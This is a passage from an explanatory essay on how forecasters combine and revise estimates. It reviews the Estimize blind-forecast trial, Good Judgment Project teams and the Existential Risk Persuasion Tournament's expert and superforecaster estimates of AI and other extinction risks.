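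The software uses each participant's votes to calculate how strong they find each argument. It subtracts the average strength of the arguments for lowering the proposed figure from the average strength of those for raising it, which gives a score between −1 and 1. A participant with a negative score must forecast below the proposed figure, and one with a positive score must forecast above it. The size of the score caps the change as a proportion of the proposed figure. If the proposed figure is 75%, a participant with a score of −0.5 may enter anything from 37.5% up to just under 75%. To go outside these limits, they must change their votes or add an argument.

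The cap works badly for unlikely events. Because the score cannot exceed 1, participants can at most double the proposed figure. If Ines proposed 3% for the fusion question, Marek could not enter his estimate of 10%, however strong his arguments were.

Irwin and colleagues tested the rules without live participants, using four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users. The researchers used software to guess from the comments how each user would have voted, and counted users as neutral on any argument they had not mentioned. The rules rejected 82% of the forecasts, and the software replaced each with the nearest allowed figure. The average Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204. Scores improved in three debates and worsened in one, from 0.174 to 0.216.

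Arguments may have had little to do with this. The researchers set each proposal at the average of the forecasts users made during that stage of the debate, so the limits pulled outlying forecasts towards it. That tends to reduce individual errors even if the arguments are worthless. The average also included forecasts from later in the same stage, which gave earlier forecasters the benefit of news they had not yet seen. A test with live users would avoid both problems if somebody proposed each figure before the others made their forecasts.

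### Separating reasons from numbers

Almost none of the gain in these experiments came from simply reconsidering an estimate. Without new information, Dalkey's students improved 13 medians and worsened 16, and the students at Pennsylvania did not improve reliably on any question. Reconsidering may help more with difficult forecasts, where someone who thinks again after a week could notice a consideration they had missed.

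Movement towards the group's figure probably accounts for most of the improvement in individuals' answers. Dalkey's students improved after seeing only medians and quartiles, and the model of the Pennsylvania chats reproduces most of the benefit without using their text. When Bolger and colleagues ensured that the majority view was no guide to the truth, the net gain disappeared.

That leaves a smaller and less certain share of the improvement to the exchange of reasons. Reasons should matter most when contributors know different things or have read the question differently. For example, when Ruth explained that she would count a fusion plant that ran for a few minutes, she resolved a difference that a median could not have revealed. Almanac questions leave little room for either kind of difference, so studies that use them probably understate how much reasons can help on a forecasting site.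 Navajas and colleagues' result also suggests that people who have to produce an answer together can reason their way to a better one than their average.

To measure the separate effects of numbers and reasons, researchers would have to assign groups at random to see nothing, only numbers, only reasons, or both. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing groups of five with groups of nine would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people. At 60 groups per condition, an experiment with four conditions and groups of ten would need 2,400. A platform could learn something with fewer people by asking each contributor to revise twice, once after seeing the numbers and once after reading the reasons, with half of the contributors getting the reasons first.

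## Randomised trials on working platforms

Researchers have also run randomised experiments on people making real forecasts over many months. On Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, the average forecast was usually more accurate when users couldn't see one another's forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament on world politics, people who saw others' forecasts did better than people who worked alone, and people in teams did better still.

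### What Estimize users looked at

Estimize opened in 2011 to anyone who wanted to forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 2,516 of its users. About a third were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology. Each upcoming earnings report had its own page showing charts of the company's past earnings, Wall Street analysts' average forecast, every Estimize forecast so far and the average of those forecasts, which the site calls the consensus.

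The site's logs recorded which pages each user opened, so Da and Huang could tell which users had kept the page open for more than five seconds before forecasting. Their main sample has 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings reports between March 2012 and March 2015. For the average report, about 36% of forecasts came from users who had first viewed the page for that long.

The logs do not record users' private evidence, such as an employee's sense of how sales were going, so Da and Huang inferred how much weight users gave it from the pattern of their errors. Suppose the consensus is $1.00, a user's own evidence suggests $1.10, and the two deserve weights of 60% and 40%. The best forecast is then $1.04. A user who regularly posts figures like $1.07 relies too much on their own evidence, so their forecasts will tend to be too high when above the consensus and too low when below it. The $1.07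 forecast is 7 cents from the consensus, and 3 of those cents (43%) are expected error. That share would be zero for someone who weighted the evidence correctly, and negative for someone who relied too little on their own evidence.

The share was 42% among users who had not opened the page, almost exactly as in the example, and 15% among those who had, which corresponds to a forecast of about $1.05. By Da and Huang's measure, viewers still gave their private information slightly more than the ideal weight for an individual forecast, though much less than non-viewers did. Da and Huang nevertheless sometimes describe viewers as "underweighting" it. The group can benefit when its members rely too much on their own evidence, because averaging double-counts the shared figure.

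Da and Huang found that people who had looked at other users' forecasts came about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings, or 0.3 cents after adjusting for differences between users. But the consensus was 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had, a large difference given the median error of 3 cents. People may look more often when a company is hard to forecast, though, and the difference fell to about 0.8 cents when Da and Huang measured the consensus against Wall Street's error on the same report.

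They also averaged the viewers' and non-viewers' forecasts separately for each report. The non-viewers' average was more accurate on 59% of reports. This comparison favours the non-viewers, because they made nearly twice as many forecasts and larger groups tend to have more accurate averages.

### Hiding the figures at random

Users may look at the page because they have little evidence of their own, so the logs cannot show whether looking caused them to rely less on that evidence. To test this, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. They randomly selected stocks, then randomly selected some of the users who arrived at those stocks' pages and showed them a page without any Estimize forecasts for the coming report. The Wall Street average remained visible, so even users with no evidence of their own had a sensible figure to use. After posting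 a blind forecast, users saw the full page and could revise.

The researchers paired each blind forecast with the one nearest in time by a different user who could see the full page, and dropped pairs whose forecasts were more than 24 hours apart. This left 103 earnings reports with at least 15 pairs each. The two groups had similar records of accuracy, and their averages always contained the same number of forecasts.

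Individual blind forecasts were about a quarter of a cent less accurate than visible ones. But they were also more varied, and their average was closer to the actual earnings than the visible average on 62 of the 103 reports. Da and Huang put the probability of a result this lopsided at less than 0.0001 if the two averages were equally good. That seems too low, since a fair coin lands heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2.4% of the time. The trial therefore provides reasonable but not overwhelming evidence for hiding the figures.

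In a pilot round with 13 stocks, the researchers compared the same people's forecasts before and after they saw other users' forecasts. Half of the blind users revised within ten minutes, when little news could have arrived. The average blind forecast was closer to the truth on ten stocks, the average revised forecast was closer on two, and they tied on one.

The blind averages were more accurate on ten stocks, but mostly by very little. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. Based on the published errors, the blind averages were closer by a total of 3.2 cents on those ten stocks and further off by 3.2 cents on the two where they did worse, mostly because of the drug company Gilead. The average error was therefore the same. With so few stocks, one company can decide the total, so this doesn't show that hiding the figures has no benefit.

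Estimize wrote on its blog that it was "floored by the results", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. In November 2015 the site began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had posted their own. In its announcement, Estimize told users that an estimate less accurate than their peers' average was still "an important part of building a better consensus".

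The best-known figures from this research come from a before-and-after comparison of the same 1,641 stocks, not from the trial. *Following the crowd* (Roddel 2019), a news article from Da's university, reports that Estimize's consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before March 2015, when users could see other estimates, and 64% of the time in the year after the November switch, when they could not.

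| Comparison | Result | How the groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-viewers' average against viewers' average, 2012–15 | Non-viewers closer on 59% of 2,127 reports | Users chose whether to look |
| Blind average against visible average, 2015 | Blind closer on 62 of 103 reports (60%) | Random selection |
| Blind average against the same users' revised average, 2015 | Blind closer on 10 of 13 stocks, revised on 2 | Same people, before and after looking |
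| Estimize's consensus against Wall Street's | Estimize closer 56.7% of the time before the switch, 64.1% after | Different years |

Other changes between those years, on Estimize or on Wall Street, could have contributed to the rise from 57% to 64%. Da and Huang checked that growth in the number of forecasters did not alone explain it. Among stocks with ten or fewer forecasts, Estimize's success rate rose from 55% to 64%. Among those with more than 30, it rose from 62% to 67%, an increase that could be due to chance.

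### When influential users forecast early

Da and Huang also measured users' influence with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A user ranked highly if many people viewed their forecasts, especially people whose own forecasts attracted many views. Users' accuracy had no effect on their rank, but when many influential users had already forecast, people who opened the page gave even less weight to their own evidence.

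The researchers used the company's share price to identify likely mistakes by influential users before the earnings came out. When influential users forecast above the consensus while the shares were falling relative to the market, later forecasts tended to follow them upward and the final consensus became less accurate. When they forecast below the consensus while the shares were falling, the final consensus became more accurate. Their forecasts had no clear effect on accuracy when the shares were rising.

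This part of the study was not randomised, but the pattern resembles that of the centralised groups in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, where everyone moved towards one person's guess whether or not it was accurate. Blind forecasting limits this influence without requiring the site to work out which popular users are wrong.

### Alone, with the crowd's figures, or in a team

The Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that competed in the tournament, also used its volunteers to test different ways of organising forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which people forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

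In the first year the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of four ways of working:

- Independent forecasters worked alone and did not see anyone else's figures.
- Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone, but they saw the distribution of other people's forecasts.
- Team forecasters joined online groups of up to 25, where they could share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. Each member still gave their own probability.
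- Traders used a prediction market.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to no training, training in probability or training in how to think through scenarios. The courses took about 45 minutes. In the probability course, people learned to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

The table gives individuals' average Brier scores in the first year, on questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the doubled Brier scale, on which a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.50.

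| Training and way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| No training, saw the crowd's figures | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| No training, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Probability training, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Probability training, saw the crowd's figures | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Probability training, in a team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

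Among untrained people, the advantage of working in a team rather than alone grew from 0.02 in the first week to 0.09 in the last, perhaps because team members needed time to find and share useful information. In these raw scores, seeing only the crowd's figures helped untrained people very little and trained people somewhat more.

The raw scores also depend on which questions people chose to answer. After the researchers adjusted for this, team members were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters, who were more accurate than people who worked alone. Both differences were clear, to about the same degree. In the second year, untrained people who worked alone did much worse than everyone else, so having either training or teamwork seems to have partly made up for lacking the other.

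The experiment cannot show how much of the team effect came from exchanging reasons, because team members also received extra training in explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism, and saw their team's score as well as their own. They could tell one another their probabilities, but the site did not systematically display those probabilities. People who wrote more comments were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 each year, but they may have been more diligent or better informed to begin with.

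Teamwork did not help on every question. One question was whether a deadly confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then in December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would produce these scores, so the difference in judgment was small. A single surprising outcome is weak evidence about whether the teams' estimates were unreasonable.

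### Did the teams' combined forecasts improve?

On Estimize, individuals' scores improved while the average forecast became less accurate. To see whether this also happened in the tournament, researchers had to score the combined forecasts from each way of working. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, did this for the first year. The teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than those of people who worked alone. Letting people see the crowd's figures also helped.

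The prediction market beat a plain average of the team forecasts. The teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who did well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extremized the result. Extremizing, which moves the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, made the most difference.

*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found much the same with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The market was more accurate than a simple average of probability forecasts, but the teams' forecasts beat the market after statistical adjustments that included weighting people by their past accuracy. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the researchers excluded superforecasters from this comparison, so a few exceptional teams cannot account for the result.

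### Teams of superforecasters

At the start of the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five teams of twelve. In the middle two weeks of a question, these superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams. In the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16.

The researchers chose these forecasters for their accuracy, so they would probably have beaten the ordinary teams even if each had worked alone. They also put in far more effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61.

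Mellers and colleagues believe that the superforecasters improved further by working together, partly because their scores did not fall back towards the average, as lucky scores would have. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the same pattern in two successive years.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), however, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so some did fall back. Either way, lasting accuracy is good evidence of skill but weak evidence about the effect of teamwork. To measure what the elite teams added, the researchers would have had to randomly assign half of the top performers to teams and leave the others to work alone.

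### Why hiding helped in one trial and sharing in the other

In all the trials, individuals became more accurate when they could see what other people thought, but the results for combined forecasts differ. Ungar and colleagues found that teams' combined forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were better too, so the difference can't be explained entirely by whether a trial scored individual or combined forecasts.

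Seeing only other people's figures helped forecasters in the tournament but hurt the group on Estimize. Access to reasons cannot explain this difference, because neither group received them. The tournament's crowd-belief forecasters did better than people who worked alone, both individually and when the researchers combined their forecasts. Teams, who could also discuss evidence, did better than the crowd-belief forecasters. Sharing reasons may explain the teams' advantage, although the extra training and team scores may have contributed.

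Repeated revision explains even less. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the researchers encouraged people to update, so errors that spread early could have disappeared later. But people in ordinary teams made an average of only 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year, and those who worked alone or saw the crowd's figures made 1.3. Estimize users made about 1.25 per earnings report. Teams also kept their advantage after Mellers and colleagues allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) names frequent updating as one of the main predictors of individual accuracy, but people who update often may also follow the news more closely.

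The platforms also rewarded people differently. Estimize gave points for beating the Wall Street average and took them away for doing worse, with much larger gains and losses for bold forecasts. The tournament paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, and published rankings. A team's score was the median of its members' scores, which gave people a reason to help their teammates and may have encouraged them to share what they knew. However, Estimize's rewards for bold forecasts should have discouraged herding, and crowd-belief forecasters did well without a shared team score.

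A more promising explanation is that the tournament asked for probabilities, and a plain average of separate probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. Satopää and colleagues measured this effect in the tournament's forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone improved the score by about 0.07 on the ordinary Brier scale by cancelling random error, but worsened it by about 0.02 by moving estimates towards 50% and losing some of the information people held.

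When people share evidence, each of them can justify a more confident forecast, so their average needs less correction towards 0% or 100%. Earnings per share have no such limits, so sharing figures on Estimize could not help in this way. This explains at most part of the teams' advantage, since they still did better after the researchers extremized the forecasts.

Satopää and colleagues also found that team members' forecasts contained less random error. Averaging therefore had less of it to remove, so the benefits of teamwork and averaging partly overlap.

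How much people can learn from one another probably matters too. Ungar and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty that nobody can remove and uncertainty that comes from a particular person being poorly informed. An election in an obscure country involves plenty of the second kind, because somebody knows a lot about it but most forecasters do not, so one useful article can improve a whole team's estimates. On Estimize, even users blind to the site's consensus could see the Wall Street average, which already summarised much of the public evidence. Seeing the consensus gave users less new information, and made them less likely to contribute their own.

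Dividing forecasters into separate teams may also have protected the combined forecast. The first-year design had about 177 people in each combination of training and working method and no more than 25 in a team, so it needed at least eight teams per combination. If discussion led one team into a mistake, the other teams could still offset it, as in Navajas and colleagues' experiment with separate small groups. On Estimize, everyone who looked saw the same page, so an influential user's mistake could reach all of them. Separate teams don't explain the success of the crowd-belief forecasters, who were not in teams.

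No trial has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The question about fusion power is more like the tournament's questions than like questions about company earnings, because it asks for a probability and few people know both how regulators license a plant and how long a reactor takes to build. But if Ines, Marek, Ruth and a thousand others all see the same page before forecasting, they will have the same problem as Estimize's users. A site could collect a blind estimate from each person, divide people into separate discussion groups, and then combine the groups' revised figures.

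## A four-month attempt at persuasion among experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances that nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) or something else would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. They first made blind estimates, then discussed them in separate teams. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. After four months, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed widely.

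### Four stages and three kinds of payment

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, organised the tournament. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about half the participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. Karger describes the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

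1. Everyone wrote down forecasts and reasons alone, before seeing anybody else's.
2. Participants joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

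Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise and together wrote more than five million words. They all answered the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much it would cost to train the largest AI system. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, including roughly three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Different readings of the question, like Ruth's and Ines's, are therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

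For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. They also paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. A prize for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so on the long-run questions participants were not paid for the accuracy of their own estimates. They could instead earn money by predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say (intersubjective forecasts).

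The institute mostly reports medians of the unpaid estimates, so nobody lost money by sticking to their view about extinction. The persuasion prizes went to people who wrote good arguments, whether or not they had learned anything from the other side.

### How far apart the groups were

The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for particular causes come from Karger's interview. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. In the AI and nuclear war rows, "experts" means specialists in that row's subject.

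| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratio between their extinction estimates is about as large for nuclear war (sevenfold) as for AI (eightfold). The ratio matters more to someone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster by multiplying its probability by its cost, while percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep the total risk below 5%.

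The last row suggests that experts do not exaggerate every danger. Geologists and astronomers have long records of asteroid impacts and similar events, so the experts and superforecasters could start from the same base rate, but no such record exists for AI.

The two groups also agreed more about AI's abilities than about its effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. The experts' median date for its arrival was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters evidently expected very capable AI within decades but thought that regulation or slow adoption would keep its effects under control.

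People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This may reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile, which would be hard to change with an argument about AI alone. Karger points out that the risks themselves may also be connected, for example if AI makes it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

### What changed between the first estimate and the last

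The original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". Beliefs shifted most clearly on the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 points | 12 |
| Last estimates | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 points | 8 |

The gap in percentage points halved only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which moved their median slightly away from the experts' figure.

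Even the experts' change may have little to do with persuasion. Karger mentions that news during those months may have reassured them that more people were working on AI safety. The change is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if each forecast counts as independent, but teammates had been reading one another's forecasts for months. Many experts also dropped out, and a before-and-after comparison is informative only if it follows the same people. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the last two leave, the median falls from 6% to 2% without anyone revising a forecast.

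The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, published one evaluation of the report in July 2024 and another in August. In a comment on the institute's announcement, it listed major suggestions that the published version did not adopt, including a request for further statistical measures and inference. It based this on a comparison of the versions by the AI model Claude. More detailed statistics would be particularly useful for the before-and-after figures, because dropout and shared discussion complicate the usual tests.

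The organisers could not measure convergence on the shorter-run questions because too few people had answered each one at the start. Karger considers this a design flaw and would ask fewer questions next time.

### Why discussion changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that the same people also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

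Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who sincerely expects AI to improve exponentially will make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100 because, as Karger said in the interview, an exponential curve looks almost flat at the beginning. People who overestimate how many others share their worries misjudge other people, but they can still judge AI correctly. Both findings also concern the worried side, but the superforecasters did not move towards the experts either.

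According to the 2025 paper, the lack of movement is puzzling if participants were updating rationally on elusive clues. It would be less puzzling if they had started with different priors, because Aumann's theorem would not then require them to agree.

The intersubjective forecasts raise a similar difficulty. People who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but this does not by itself show that the lower estimates are more accurate. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, so when the typical answer is low, people with low estimates will predict it better than people with high estimates, whoever is right about the danger.

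A commenter on the institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Several participants also described their experience in the comments. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on old notes. The participant said the teams felt like "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

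Fatigue probably reduced the number of revisions, but it cannot be the main explanation if the institute is right that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. Karger also believes that most of those who left would not have changed their estimates much, though this is a guess. The institute later gave 22 people much more time to discuss only AI, and they hardly converged either.

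Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a written exchange with long gaps between replies. They wanted video calls and a chat server to examine the assumptions behind each disagreement. The organisers provided neither calls nor a facilitator like the one in the IDEA protocol.

Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In some threads, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives personal estimates of these risks. A superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion would stall. In others, one participant pointed out a fact that the other had overlooked, and the other revised. This suggests that a comment can easily supply a missing fact, but that two people who disagree about whether an expert's opinion counts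 as evidence can exchange comments for months without either having a reason to revise.

One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The design could well have had this effect, because people spent a whole stage with their own group before meeting the other side. But every participant went through the stages in the same order, so we can't know what would have happened if the organisers had mixed the teams from the start. The Good Judgment Project's successful teams don't help answer this, because the researchers did not form them around two sides of an argument.

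The participants were volunteers, and the organisers do not claim that they represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. These effects could have made the initial gap larger or smaller. They explain less about why the gap persisted, although people who have spent years on a subject will already have heard most of the arguments.

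The tournament had no comparison group, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A trial could assign some pairs of experts and superforecasters to exchange written comments and others to talk on calls with a facilitator. A cheaper trial could vary only whether people met with their own side first.

### The same question in percentages and in odds

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through the website Prolific. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the experts' and the superforecasters' answers. The researchers then asked them again, this time for odds, and showed them eight or ten known probabilities for comparison, some of them very low. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction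 caused by AI.

Five per cent is 1 in 20, so the first of these answers had fallen by a factor of 750,000, a far larger change than any argument produced in four months of discussion.

In a later survey, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest figure that remained. They probably meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me". Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the odds or the list of examples had made the difference, since the survey changed both at once. One commenter suggested testing this by showing some people rare events expressed as percentages and others mostly common events expressed as odds.

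Comparisons can also correct a bad guess. In the interview, Rodriguez first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 or so that Karger gave as the right answer. This is only one example, but it shows that neither the lower nor the higher answers in the public survey are automatically the biased ones.

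Nobody has repeated the survey with the experts or the superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts had mostly thought through their views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the median estimates for extinction caused by AI would be 3.8 in a million and 3 in a million, and the disagreement that participants debated for four months would nearly disappear.

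That is an extreme case, and the figures for asteroids and other natural causes are evidence against it. Both groups gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so they were willing to use very small numbers when they had a base rate. Without a base rate, it is harder to know whether someone who writes 0.4% would reject 0.04%.

### Which forecasts were accurate by 2025

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the Forecasting Research Institute's first accuracy results, published in September 2025. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting all short-, medium- and long-run versions.

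Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

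| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 64 to 1. But they are closely related, since a general improvement in language models would make all of them more likely, so the evidence is much weaker than that and perhaps not much stronger than a single result.

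The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which helps to explain why the two groups' overall scores were level.

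The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters, a far larger gap than the one between the groups. An organiser who wanted good short-run forecasts would have gained much more by combining everyone's forecasts than by working out which group to trust.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where skilled forecasters have little chance to stand out.

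### Why the dispute remains open

The institute also checked whether the participants who had been most accurate so far gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run skill may be unrelated to judgment about extinction, but it is equally possible that 38 questions, many of them easy to forecast by extending a trend line, measure individual skill too poorly to reveal a modest relationship.

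The people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the near future. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar median forecasts on the short-run questions. An outcome is not evidence for either side over the other if both gave it the same probability. The AI results do distinguish the experts as a group from the superforecasters as a group, but a group can be right about the pace of progress and still be wrong about what powerful AI will do. Karger observed that even among the experts, forecasts of spending on the largest AI systems were only weakly related to beliefs about risk.

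Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%. Survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figures, so it would barely count in their favour. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups did disagree on some of them. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. If he has, that would be strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. It would be weaker evidence about extinction, because they gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 even though they expected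 advanced AI by 2060.

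## Searching for the questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament with fewer participants, more time and a single subject, AI. Besides arguing about the risk by 2100, participants now also had to look for cruxes, preferably questions that would resolve by 2030 and change somebody's long-run estimate.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

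Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an *adversarial collaboration* in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Opponents in such a project have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

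Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The two sides argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Some tournament participants had said they wanted such calls.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
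| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not credit the discussion for their revisions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, but their median rose. One sceptic doubled an estimate only because most other people's were higher.

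### How to score a crux

Another sceptic raised the question of future revisions on a call, and guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their own forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the current forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold. This is sound reasoning. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" answer to the crux,

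P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

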